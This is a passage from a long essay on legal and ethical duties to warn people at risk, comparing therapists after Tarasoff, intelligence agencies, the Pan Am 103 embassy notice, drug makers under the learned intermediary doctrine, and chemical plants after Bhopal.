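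California therapists therefore do not always have to tell the victim, but to get the immunity they must try to tell both the victim and the police. A therapist who thinks a warning would make things worse can try something else, such as getting the patient into hospital, but may then have to persuade a court that this was reasonable. However, a separate law requires therapists to report a patient who makes such a threat to the local police within 24 hours, as the therapists' association CAMFT explains in *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*.

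Felthous (2006) asks in *Warning a Potential Victim of a Person's Dangerousness* whether a warning is the clinician's duty or the victim's right. When a patient is safely in hospital, a therapist whose only duty is to protect may have done enough. But if the victim has a right to know, she should still hear about the threat, perhaps because the patient will be discharged one day. California's statute is closer to the first view.

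### Did the laws save lives?

Most other states adopted some rule after *Tarasoff*, at different times and in different forms. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) used these differences to test whether the laws reduced killings, and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by about 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

An earlier version, in Edwards's dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), compares each state's homicide rates before and after each law, using data from 1981 to 2003. The model allows for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and each state's own trend, and it controls for factors such as unemployment, police spending, cocaine use and suicide rates. Laws that only permitted a therapist to warn had no significant effect. The estimated effect of mandatory laws was larger for killings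 by people the victim knew, as one would expect if the laws were responsible, since a therapist can seldom identify a stranger as the target. The laws had almost no apparent effect on manslaughter, car theft or robbery, so a general rise in crime is a less likely explanation.

Edwards proposes a mechanism close to Clark's, in which patients hide their violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and therapists avoid risky patients or do not ask about violence. In one survey Edwards cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. Edwards admits that therapists who dislike being liable have a reason to exaggerate.

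The study gives serious reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths, but it has important limits. It has no data on individual patients, so it cannot show whether anyone who killed had avoided treatment because of a law, or how many people warnings saved. States also chose when to pass their laws, and homicide rates were changing quickly in those years for reasons researchers still dispute. The estimated effect is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides, and a 5% rise in all homicides would equal half of that, though Edwards notes that the laws could also affect people who never enter treatment. California adds nothing to the estimate because its duty was already in place when the data begin.

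The study also does not compare warning victims with warning police. If Edwards is right, it may be better to let therapists decide when to break a confidence, but that does not settle whom they should tell.

### Warnings from intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies have a similar duty under Intelligence Community Directive 191, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in July 2015. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), the duty applies when an agency acquires credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must warn "the intended victim or those responsible for protecting the intended victim, as appropriate", whether or not the victim is American.

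Agencies can waive the duty if the victim already knows of the threat, or if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations. They can also waive it if they reasonably believe that the victim is a terrorist, a drug trafficker or involved in violent crime, or if the victim is in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict. The waiver for sources and methods is probably the hardest for outsiders to judge, since almost any warning reveals that someone was listening. An agency can reduce that problem by delivering the warning anonymously.

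The word "or" lets an agency warn the protector instead of the victim. This is reasonable for a minister with bodyguards but can be disastrous for a dissident, because the obvious protector abroad is often the person's own government. That government was the threat to Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living in the United States, who was killed in a Saudi consulate in 2018, apparently on the orders of the Saudi crown prince.

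The public does not know whether any agency had information that should have led it to warn Khashoggi. The US government said it had "no advance information" of the attack, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists sued for the records, and the agencies refused to confirm or deny that they had any. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal on national security grounds in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2021). The directive requires agencies to keep records of the warnings they give, but outsiders may be unable to find out whether an agency failed to give one.

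Congress added to the rules in December 2025, mainly because of concern about Iranian plots against former officials. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*, an agency that warns an American in the United States must also immediately tell the director of the FBI and anyone responsible for the person's federal protection. As in California, both the potential victim and the people who can help hear of the threat. But the new rule leaves Directive 191 in force, so it does not help a foreign journalist whom an agency decides not to warn.

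### When those who can act do not

If a warner tells only the people who can act, everyone else depends on those people being competent and willing. Tarasoff's safety depended on a few officers' impression of Poddar and on Powelson's decision to drop the matter, and she knew about neither. If she or her parents had known of the threat, they could have asked the police why he was free. An official can close the file, but people whose own lives are at stake have a strong reason to keep asking.

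This argument for also warning the exposed person does not depend on their having a right to know. It is strongest when that person can do something useful alone, as Tarasoff could, and when telling one more person has few drawbacks. It also gets stronger with time. When Moore wrote his letter, he could reasonably expect the police to deal with Poddar, but he had much less reason to after they released him. Someone who warns only those able to act should at least find out what they did, while there is still time to warn the person in danger.

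## The Pan Am 103 threat: embassy staff were told and passengers were not

Unlike Poddar's threat, which was against only one person, a bomb threat against an airline concerns everyone who might fly with it. Officials who warn some of those people have to explain why they did not warn the rest. The US government had to explain this in December 1988, when a bomb destroyed a Pan Am plane a week after the US embassy in Moscow had put up a notice about a threat to Pan Am flights.

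### The telephone call and the notice

On December 5, 1988, an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that within two weeks a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am plane flying from Frankfurt to the United States. The caller named two people who would organise the attack, both with ties to the Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian terrorist group.

The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) gives the fullest account of what followed. Embassy staff reported the threat to the State Department, and a security officer at the US consulate in Frankfurt told Pan Am. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, issued a security bulletin before it knew whether the threat was credible, partly to give airlines accurate information instead of rumours.

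Until then, the bulletin had gone to people who could do something about a bomb. But the State Department forwarded it to all its European posts and to embassies as far away as Singapore and Dakar, and the Defense Department sent it to its security units worldwide. The Commission estimated that thousands of government employees saw it, many of whom had nothing to do with protecting Pan Am's planes.

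The bulletin reached the Moscow embassy on December 9 in an unclassified cable. Americans in Moscow usually flew home on Pan Am through Frankfurt, and staff who had read the cable felt they could not justify knowing about the threat when others did not. The senior staff decided to post a notice, and the ambassador agreed. The embassy cabled its plan to the FAA, which never replied.

The embassy posted the notice on December 14. It gave the airline, the route and the two-week period, but did not mention the Finnish woman. Travellers could decide whether to change their plans, provided they still flew on an American airline. Gilbert (2023), in *Pan Am 103 and the Birth of No Double Standard*, recalls that the embassy's press office, where he worked, made sure a copy was displayed in the cafeteria, which was also open to business people, exchange scholars and American reporters. Most of the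 roughly 2,000 Americans in Moscow could have seen the notice, but no journalist published a story about it that week.

On December 21 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The flight had begun in Frankfurt and was on its way from London to New York. The bombing killed all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The next morning an ABC crew filmed the notice in the cafeteria, and within hours Americans heard on television that the embassy had been warned.

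### What people did with the warnings

Many people came to believe that officials had used the warning to save themselves. The Commission looked for evidence of this in Pan Am's booking records and the embassy's travel records, and found one person who had changed plans because of the threat, a civilian contractor in Moscow who was booked through Frankfurt on December 16 and took a direct flight on December 18 instead. Bookings and cancellations on Pan Am's flights from Frankfurt that month were normal. At least two American civilians outside Moscow had heard something about the threat and boarded Flight 103 anyway, and 31 US government personnel died on it. The belief has lasted nonetheless. According to a later account from the Progressive Policy Institute, government employees in Frankfurt avoided the disaster because of their privileged position.

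The warnings to people who could act did not achieve much either. Pan Am began special screening of Finnish women transferring at Frankfurt but changed nothing else there. It had also received a much more relevant warning, an FAA bulletin of November 18 about a bomb inside a radio cassette player. West German police had found the bomb in a terrorist group member's car after raiding the group in late October. The FAA described the device, cautioned that X-rays would probably miss it, and urged airlines to match every checked bag to a passenger. The bomb on Flight 103 was also in a radio cassette player. But some months earlier Pan Am had stopped matching bags that came from other airlines, and was only X-raying them.

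The Commission could not say for certain that better procedures would have stopped the bomb, but it found that the FAA had no way to check whether airlines had received a bulletin or what they had done about it. As in the Tarasoff case, the people who gave the warning did not follow it up. After the bombing, the FAA began requiring airlines to acknowledge its security directives within 24 hours and, within 72 hours, to report what they had done.

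### Why the dispute outlived the hoax

By December 10, Finnish police had decided the Helsinki call was not credible, because it closely resembled calls to the Israeli embassy there earlier in the year. Senior US officials agreed but kept this from the FAA, fearing the airlines would relax. The Moscow staff therefore posted their notice four days after the police had dismissed the threat, and did not learn that it was a hoax until the following April. Every government that investigated the call concluded that it was unconnected to the bombing.

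This finding refutes the claim that officials had known about the attack on Flight 103, but not the complaint about fairness, which concerns what officials believed when they decided whom to tell. In Steigleder's example, Smith wrongs Jones by pulling the trigger even though the pistol turns out to be empty. Likewise, if it is wrong to tell some travellers about a threat that seems real and hide it from others, it is still wrong if the threat turns out to be false. A passenger who had believed the hoax and changed airlines would have survived, though only by chance.

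The complaint fits the Moscow notice less well than it first appears, because the staff there were trying to end a privilege they already had. One of them testified that the cable had gone to whoever the communications officer happened to send it to, and that they could either leave things like that or tell more people. The earlier circulation of the bulletin to thousands of officials is a better example of unfairness, since many of them had no more need of it than any other traveller. It was also unfair among officials. An employee at the Paris embassy, who had been working in London in December 1988, was angry when he later learned of the threat, because his wife had flown on Pan Am that month.

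### For and against telling the public

Two months after the bombing, Ambassador Paul Bremer, who led the State Department's work on terrorism, told a congressional committee why the government did not routinely announce threats (Bremer 1989, in *Terrorism*). Its policy was to report credible threats to the people who could counter them, such as airport security officials. He argued that routine announcements would encourage copycats, causing panic at first and indifference later. If officials could not counter a credible and specific threat on the spot, they would recommend cancelling the flight or else issue a public advisory. Bremer also insisted that there could be no double standard between officials and the public. Another State Department official, Clayton McManaway, told senators that the notice posted in Moscow had broken government policy, according to The Herald's *Officials did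 not cancel trips on Lockerbie flight*.

The Commission also heard that publicity could expose intelligence sources and would help terrorists by damaging airlines. To the families, the notice to embassy staff meant that some people might have saved their lives by choosing another flight, a choice the passengers on Flight 103 never had. Supporters of public notice also argued that airport security was too weak to stop some attacks, and that passengers were entitled to know of a threat when deciding whether to accept the risk.

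Good evidence supported the worry about false alarms. The FAA counted 6,322 bomb threats against US aircraft from 1980 to 1989, and none led to an explosion or the discovery of a real bomb. That record is still statistically compatible with about one threat in 2,100 being genuine, and nobody knows how many attacks extra security deterred. A passenger might reasonably avoid a threatened flight at those odds. But if airlines announced about 600 threats a year, passengers would soon stop listening, and hoaxers would make more calls.

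An incident a year after Lockerbie showed how passengers might respond to a single announcement. Northwest Airlines received an anonymous threat against its December 30, 1989 flight from Paris to Detroit, and the Swedish press reported it. Northwest then confirmed the threat publicly and let passengers rebook without penalty. Only a small fraction of the roughly 130 people with reservations flew, and the plane landed safely. The warning was a false alarm that disrupted most passengers' journeys, but they clearly wanted to decide for themselves and were able to act on the warning.

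The Commission concluded that passengers are entitled to hear of a threat if it is credible and specific enough to help them avoid it, and officials cannot be sure of stopping it. It rejected both routine silence and routine publicity. As an example, it imagined reliable intelligence that a terrorist group would bomb a flight on one airline's Madrid to New York route sometime in the next month, using explosives that airport equipment was unlikely to detect. The Commission thought officials should tell the public in this case, because cancelling about 50 flights would be excessive and extra searches would probably fail. The heads of security at the major US airlines agreed that the public should get notice in such a case, but thought the airline should give it.

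Having specific information about a threat is not always a reason to tell the public. Knowing the flight number helps passengers stay away, but it also lets guards search that plane thoroughly or cancel the flight. The names and passport numbers of three suspects would help the police a great deal but would be of little use to travellers.

The Commission was much stricter about telling only some travellers. It said a threat should either stay with the people who need it for intelligence or security work or be made public, with "no middle ground". It acknowledged that this would be hard on officials. Raymond Smith, a diplomat at the Moscow embassy, testified that he would have wanted his own family to know about the threat, and had then asked himself "what right do I have to use this information" while others went without it. The Commission replied that part of an official's job is to keep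 threats they learn of through work even from their families.

### The 1990 law

Congress cited the Commission's report in the findings of the Aviation Security Improvement Act (*Public Law 101-604*, 1990). The part about warnings is now section 44905 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Information about threats to civil aviation*. If officials cannot adequately protect a flight, the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must cancel it. In other cases, designated officials decide whether public notice is in the best interest of the country and the travelling public. The president's guidelines for these officials must provide for seven factors.

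| Factor | How it bears on telling the public |
|---|---|
| (A) How specific the threat is | A precise threat is easier for travellers to avoid, but also easier for guards to stop |
| (B) How credible the intelligence is | Low credibility rules out most anonymous calls |
| (C) Whether officials can counter the threat effectively | The less they can do, the stronger the case for notice |
| (D) Protection of intelligence sources and methods | Counts against notice that would reveal how officials found out |
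| (E) Cancelling flights instead | Can make notice unnecessary |
| (F) Whether passengers and crew could reduce their own risk after public notice | Favors notice if they can, for example by changing flights |
| (G) Anything else the head of the TSA considers appropriate | Leaves room for concerns such as copycats |

Factor (F) concerns what individual passengers can do about a threat. It is only one of several considerations, so officials may still announce a threat that passengers can do little about, although the passengers' helplessness counts against it. People who have not yet boarded can nearly always decline to fly, so the factor usually favors telling them if the threat names an airline or a route. It gives little support to telling people already in the air, like the passenger with the loose engine panel.

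The list does not include the Commission's idea that passengers are entitled to decide which risks to accept. An official could consider it under (G) or as part of the travelling public's interest, but the section does not require this.

Under subsection (e), officials may notify selected potential travellers of a threat only if the threat applies to them alone. For example, they could privately warn a delegation that a terrorist group had singled out, but they could not warn just one group of Pan Am's customers about a bomb that might be on any Pan Am flight from Frankfurt. The limit covers only notice to travellers, so officials can still tell airline security staff, who need the information to protect the flight. Subsection (f) also requires the TSA to let as few people as possible know about threats, as long as this does not hamper security or public notice. An agency can comply with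 subsection (e) by telling no travellers at all.

### The State Department's policy

The State Department later applied the same principle to threats outside aviation. Its *Consular Information Program, Messages for U.S. Citizens, and the No Double Standard* (2012) states that if the department shares threat information with the "official U.S. community", it should generally make the same or similar information available to other Americans affected by the threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Helping U.S. Citizens Abroad During a Crisis* describes the policy similarly, and includes officials' families among those whose knowledge of a threat triggers it.

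In practice, the policy mostly controls what embassy staff may do when they first learn of a threat. Under the 2012 rules they report it to Washington and otherwise tell only people who could find out more, help counter the threat or help decide who should hear of it. These limits cover telephone conversations as well as newsletters. If staff want to warn their colleagues, they must ask for permission to warn other Americans as well. They may give a warning without approval only if lives depend on immediate notice and there is no time to ask.

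Officials also assess whether a threat is credible, specific and impossible to counter. If such a threat is aimed at Americans in general, the embassy issues a public message. If it is aimed at one company's employees, the department may warn only those employees, much as agencies warn an individual target under Directive 191. Embassies should usually leave the names of threatened hotels out of public messages, because the attackers might switch to a hotel that people now think is safe.

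Gilbert takes pride in the Moscow notice and credits it with bringing about this policy. Yet under the policy, he and his colleagues would have needed Washington's approval for the cable's warning before posting anything. If Washington had refused, they could not have told anyone, including their own staff.

Companies and private travellers are still treated somewhat unequally. In 1988 the State Department ran an electronic bulletin board on security for American companies abroad, which carried news of the radio cassette bombs. Individual travellers had no access to it, and the Commission wanted it opened to them. The department's partnership with those companies, the Overseas Security Advisory Council, still does not serve private travellers, according to OSAC's *About Us*. The 2012 rules reduce the problem. If an embassy warns the council's members in a country of a specific and credible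 threat that nobody can counter, it must also warn other Americans there.

The policy also covers only Americans, although people from 21 countries died at Lockerbie. A government may owe its own citizens more than others, but that is a weak reason not to warn a foreigner in the next seat. The aviation statute's limit on selective notice, by contrast, applies to travellers of any nationality.

More recently, after the United States and Israel began military operations against Iran on February 28, 2026, some members of Congress complained that the State Department should have contacted Americans in the region beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Assisting and Evacuating U.S. Citizens Abroad During International Crises* (2026) suggests that Congress could make an ordered departure of embassy staff trigger advice to other Americans to leave. Public warnings would then depend on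 what the government does for its employees as well as on what it tells them. But a public warning or a visible evacuation of staff before the attack might have revealed that it was coming.

### The fairness argument

Suppose an official warns only one of two people who are equally exposed to a danger and equally able to avoid it. The official can hardly justify this by calling the information useless or unreliable, since it was good enough for the first person, and so needs another reason to withhold it from the second. This argument does not show that the official had to warn anyone, and it is weaker when the second person cannot use the warning. But passengers in Frankfurt or London could have changed airlines at least as easily as an embassy employee in Moscow, where Pan Am was the only American airline.

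There are sometimes good reasons to warn some people and not others. Pan Am's head of security needed the bulletin to protect passengers, whether or not he was planning to fly himself. Large technology firms that get early notice of a software flaw are harder to classify, because they are both defenders and exposed to the flaw themselves. Telling a few people may also cause fewer copycat threats than telling everyone, but only if those few keep the warning to themselves, and they are unlikely to do that when it is posted on a cafeteria wall.

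The best defence of warning embassy staff is that the government had helped to put them at risk by requiring them to fly on American airlines. It therefore arguably had a stronger duty to warn them than to warn tourists. That is a good reason to tell the staff, but it does not justify withholding the warning from tourists. The notice did not even release the staff from the requirement.

A rule against selective warnings can also do harm. If an embassy may not warn its staff until it can warn everyone, and Washington takes a day to decide, some people whom a private warning would have saved may die, and the delay makes nobody else safer. The fairness argument does not require the embassy to wait. A hotel guest who smells smoke and has time to knock on only three doors should knock on them, because lack of time is a good reason for not reaching the rest.

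The Commission's stricter rule is easier to defend as a way to give officials a personal stake in deciding whether to warn the public. The officials who make that decision are also the people best placed to protect themselves quietly, and if they may do so, they lose a strong personal reason to decide well. An official who cannot tip off a relative booked on the threatened flight has a strong reason to get the plane searched, the flight cancelled or the warning published.

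## Prescription drugs: warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under American law, the makers of most products have to warn the people who use them. But under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, a company that sells a prescription drug, or a medical device that needs a prescription, generally has to warn only the doctor. The doctrine takes into account that patients, unlike the passengers in the Pan Am case, usually have someone whose job includes discussing the danger with them.

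### How the doctrine works

Suppose a company learns that its new painkiller can damage the liver and warns doctors. Before prescribing the drug, a doctor weighs that risk against the possible benefit to a particular patient, who may already have a weak liver. The doctor then tells the patient whatever matters to the decision, and the patient accepts or refuses the drug. Under California's version of the rule, as Justice Groban (2024) explains in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, if the company warned the doctor properly but the doctor kept quiet, the patient can sue the doctor but not the company. If the company's warning to the doctor was inadequate, the patient can sue the company, even though it never had to warn the patient directly.

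In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), Judge Wisdom based the doctrine on the doctor's expertise. Drugs are complicated, and the prescribing doctor knows about both the drug and the patient. Doctors also control access to the drug, so a warning that reaches all of them can affect every decision to take it. Courts have added that direct warnings might frighten patients out of treatment they need or undermine their trust in their doctors, and that companies had no practical way to reach patients.

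These reasons require more of a doctor than the capacity criterion requires of the operator at the chemical plant. The operator only has to shut the valve and need not speak to the neighbours, whereas a doctor has to reduce the patient's risk and explain any risk that remains.

### Two kinds of warning

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998), a summary of the common law that courts often follow, covers prescription drugs in section 6(d) of its volume on products liability. A company must give reasonable warnings to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". It must warn the patient if it knows, or has reason to know, that the providers will not be in that position. This rule is close to using the capacity criterion first and the exposure criterion when the first one fails.

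Comment i to section 2 of the same volume distinguishes two purposes of a warning. A *risk-reduction warning* tells people how to make a harm less likely or less severe, for instance by not drinking alcohol with a pill. An *informed-choice warning* tells people about a risk that care cannot remove, such as a stroke that one user in 10,000 will have whatever they do, so that they can decide whether to accept it. Sellers must warn of such a risk if it is not obvious or generally known and reasonable users would think it significant in deciding whether to use the product. This duty applies even when users can do nothing to make the product safer, because they can still decline to use it.

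A risk-reduction warning is best given to whoever can take the precaution, who may not be the user. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) pointed out that the new Restatement extends warnings to other people who can reduce or avoid the harm. An informed-choice warning is most useful to the person who would bear the risk. Section 6(d) mentions only reducing risks, which fits the stroke poorly, since a doctor can prevent it only by not prescribing the pill. The comments to the section fill this gap by stating that the doctor is expected to give the patient enough information to choose.

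A doctor's expertise also helps more with some risks than with others. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, divide users into those who would be better off without a product and those who benefit from it. A warning does good when people in the first group stop using the product, and does harm when it scares off people in the second or makes people anxious without changing what they do.

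Suppose that 1,000 patients take a drug, which costs 100 of them 10 units of health each and gives the other 900 a gain of 5 units each. A leaflet persuades 30% of each group to stop. This saves 300 units for the first group but costs the second 1,350. Doctors with test results might instead take 80 of the first group off the drug and only 9 of the second, for a net gain of 755 units. Even if only a third of doctors acted on the warning, the gain would be about 250. (These invented figures leave out anxiety.)

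The calculation depends on doctors being able to tell the two groups apart. No test can do that if an unavoidable risk falls on everyone equally. Whether the drug is worth taking then depends partly on how much each patient minds the risk, which a doctor can find out only by telling the patient about it.

### Warnings that could not help

Section 18 of a later Restatement volume, on physical and emotional harm, gives a general rule about warnings. People whose conduct creates a risk can be negligent for failing to warn of it if they know or have reason to know that the risk exists and that those encountering it will be unaware of it, and if a warning might reduce the risk.

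"Might" sets a low standard. A warning to passengers about the loose engine panel would meet it at the gate, but probably not once the plane is in the air. Under the section, a warning also does not excuse people from taking further precautions if a foreseeable risk remains, so the airline should fix the panel as well.

Wisdom discusses some Texas cases in which courts found no duty to warn of extremely rare allergic reactions. The reasoning is that people who don't know they have the allergy would assume the warning was meant for someone else and ignore it. This treats a warning as useless because people *would* not act on it, even though they could. That may be true of most people, but it overlooks the unusually cautious person who would have avoided the product.

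### Vaccination without a doctor

In September 1962 the US Surgeon General reported that one type of live polio vaccine was causing polio, mostly in adults, at a rate of less than one case per million doses. He passed on his committee's advice to limit mass campaigns with that type to children. In December another report allowed for vaccinating adults "only with the full recognition of its very small risk".

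The following March, Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took the vaccine at a clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. Within a month Davis developed polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. A salesman for the maker, Wyeth, had told the local medical society about the risk, and each 100-dose bottle came with a printed warning. But nobody told the pharmacist, who did not read the warning, and the posters urging people to get vaccinated did not mention any danger.

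In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.*, Judge Merrill (1968) accepted that warning the doctor is normally enough. But no doctor had weighed the risk for each person taking Wyeth's vaccine, so Wyeth had to warn those people itself or require the medical society to do so. One judge dissented because the society knew of the risk and had taken charge of the vaccination programme.

Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to need a warning. Merrill compared that risk with the risk of going without the vaccine. The Surgeon General's report had predicted about 0.9 cases of natural polio per million people over 20 in 1962, so the two risks were about equal for an adult, and the choice between them was not obvious. The medical society may have been right that vaccinating everyone was in the public interest, but in Merrill's view that did not entitle the society or Wyeth to make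 the choice for each person. The public interest in vaccinating adults like Davis was also weaker, because children were the main spreaders of the virus.

The intermediary was better informed in *Reyes*, which the defence lawyer Bexis (2020) calls probably the most significant of the mass-vaccination cases. In 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave the vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who developed polio about two weeks later. The nurse had read Wyeth's warning, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents. Wyeth said it had not known that the clinic would give the vaccine without involving a doctor. But its expert witness testified that everyone in the industry knew most people got the vaccine in mass programmes or at county clinics. The court upheld a $200,000 verdict for the family.

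The court also presumed that Anita's parents would have acted on a warning. That is open to doubt, since Wyeth had presented evidence of a polio epidemic in the county, which would have made refusing the vaccine dangerous. But her parents might have had a third option, because by the time of the trial some local paediatricians were giving babies a killed-virus vaccine first, to build up antibodies before the live one. A mother who knew about the risk could have asked for that, so an informed-choice warning might also have worked as a risk-reduction warning.

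Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, makers of childhood vaccines are not liable merely for failing to warn patients directly, but whoever administers the vaccine must first give the patient or parent a government information sheet. Families like the one in *Reyes* therefore receive a warning without the maker having to find them.

### Drugs advertised to patients

Norplant was a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of a woman's arm. Women who sued its maker, again Wyeth, said the company had advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning that removing it could cause pain and permanent scars. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, Justice O'Hern (1999) held for the New Jersey Supreme Court that a company that advertises a drug to patients may also have to warn them. If the company had followed the federal drug regulator's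 rules, courts would presume that its warning was adequate.

O'Hern argued that advertising undermines most of the grounds for the doctrine. Drug companies spent $1.3 billion on advertising to consumers in 1998, so they could hardly claim to be unable to reach patients. Patients also could not always rely on doctors to pass warnings along. In a 1997 survey of 1,000 patients, only a third had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects of the drugs they were taking, though some of the others may have forgotten being told.

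But unlike Glynn Davis, every woman who used Norplant had seen a doctor. A federal appeals court applied the doctrine to Norplant under Texas law that same year. A better argument for O'Hern's ruling is that the company had chosen to speak to patients and, if the allegations were true, told them only about Norplant's benefits. He thought misinforming patients was worse than not informing them.

West Virginia's highest court went further in a case about Nancy Gellner, who died suddenly in 1999 on the third day after she started taking the drug Propulsid. The manufacturer said it had warned her doctor adequately and that he should never have prescribed the drug, given her other illnesses and medicines. The doctor said the warnings were inadequate. In *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, Chief Justice Davis (2007) called the usual reasons for the doctrine "largely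 outdated and unpersuasive", mainly because of advertising and the internet. The court held that drug companies had the same duty as other manufacturers to warn consumers.

The Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule* objects that advertising was not at issue in the case. The court's argument is also insufficient, since patients do not become able to judge a dangerous combination of drugs just because a company can reach them. A dissent at the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia (2007) favoured keeping the doctrine with the Restatement's exceptions. But if the company was right about Gellner, a simple list of illnesses and medicines to avoid might have led her to question the prescription. Like Tatiana Tarasoff, she depended on someone else's judgement and had little chance to notice a mistake.

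Justice Maynard (2007) agreed with the majority in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* and worried about who would pay. He imagined a patient suing over a heavily advertised drug. Under the doctrine, the company could get out of the case and leave a small-town doctor as the only defendant.

In 2016 the West Virginia legislature overrode the ruling. Under section 55-7-30 of the state's code, a patient who sues over an inadequate drug warning must show that the company unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers in a position to reduce the risk. Arizona's highest court also adopted section 6(d) that year, according to Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*.

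### When the patient would have refused

Michelle Himes, the patient in *Himes*, had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help. She then had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. She says that she was told only about short-term memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had not warned her doctor of permanent brain damage and severe amnesia. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even after a stronger warning, so Somatics argued that the lack of one had made no difference.

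The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. A patient can show that a missing warning caused her injury by proving that her doctor would have passed it on, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment even though the doctor still recommended it. Groban reasoned that if only the doctor's decision counted, the rule requiring doctors to get a patient's informed consent would be unnecessary.

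It is not enough for Himes to say she would have refused the treatment, because an injured patient judges with hindsight. A court must also consider how ill she was, what else she had tried and how well established the treatment was. Groban thought it might be rare for a prudent person to refuse a last-resort treatment that a doctor believed necessary to save their life, and left the federal courts to decide whether this was such a case. The test is harder on patients than the presumption in *Reyes*, which requires the company to show that a warning would have been ignored.

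The court also rejected Himes's claim that Somatics should have warned her directly once it had failed to warn her doctor. In California the warning still goes to the doctor, but part of its purpose is to let the patient overrule the doctor. Steven Boranian, a lawyer who writes for a drug-industry defence blog, stresses that the decision changed only the rule on causation, and complains that patients' lawyers are already trying to extend it further.

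The court did not decide what happens if a doctor never reads the warnings. Somatics' lawyer said Himes's doctor had read none of the company's materials. If that defeats a claim, patients with the least attentive doctors will find it hardest to sue the company.

### When an intermediary can stand in for the people exposed

These cases suggest five conditions under which warning an able intermediary is an adequate substitute for warning the people at risk.

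| Condition | Ordinary prescription | Clinic in West Yellowstone |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediary receives and understands the warning | Usually | The medical society did, but the pharmacist did not |
| The intermediary advises each exposed person | Yes | No |
| The intermediary knows enough about each person to judge their risk | Usually | No |
| The intermediary explains the risks that care cannot remove | Sometimes | No |
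| Each person can still refuse | Yes | Yes, but without knowing of any reason to |

When nobody advises each exposed person, the middle three conditions fail, and the freedom to refuse is worth much less. There is still good reason to send an expert body the risk-reduction warning, because it may understand the warning and reduce the danger for everyone at once, as the plant operator can for ten thousand strangers. But it cannot decide for each of those strangers whether the remaining risk is worth taking. If they can decline that risk, they need an informed-choice warning from the risk imposer or from someone the imposer has arranged to give it.

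All these patients, or their parents, could have refused the product, so the cases offer little guidance about people who cannot refuse a risk.

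## Chemical plants and water suppliers: informing the neighbours

Patients can turn down a drug, but people who live beside a chemical plant can seldom escape its risks without moving. In Bhopal, a city in central India, most neighbours of a Union Carbide pesticide plant did not know what the risk was. On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical, escaped from the plant as gas, killing thousands of people and injuring about half a million.

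Nobody had told the residents that a wet cloth over the nose and mouth would give some protection, and many ran, which made them breathe in more gas. The plant had a public siren, but staff switched it off soon after it started, following a procedure meant to avoid alarming the neighbours about small leaks. People who could have reduced the harm were also badly informed. Doctors at the city's hospitals did not know at first which gas had poisoned their patients or how to treat them. The company had therefore failed to adequately warn both the people who were exposed and those who could act.

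Union Carbide made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia, where a leak of a different chemical sent more than 100 people to hospital in August 1985. The following year Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

### Planners and the public

One part of the Act is mainly meant to warn those who can act. Plants must tell state officials, fire departments and local emergency planning committees which hazardous chemicals they hold. The committees use this information to write a plan for accidents and must review it every year. A fire crew that knows a warehouse contains chlorine can bring the right equipment and tell people whether to leave or stay indoors. The committees must also give residents information about chemicals in their area.

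Another part, the Toxics Release Inventory, is for everyone. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) explains that it applies to factories with at least ten full-time employees that make or use more than a set amount of a listed chemical. They must report how much they release to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which puts the figures in a public database. Before 1987 nobody had tracked these releases. A neighbour can do little alone about a factory's emissions, so the inventory relies on publicity to make companies cut them.

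Giving the information only to planners would have been risky, because many of the committees are not working. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236, nearly a third of the total, that were inactive or of unknown status. A plant near an inactive committee can submit every form the law requires without anyone using them, much as the FAA sent out bulletins without finding out what airlines did about them.

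### Worst-case accidents

The inventory mostly covers what factories release in normal operation. Under 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, plants with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals must also file a risk management plan with EPA. The plan describes the plant's past accidents and emergency arrangements, and estimates how far a worst-case release could travel and how many people live within that distance.

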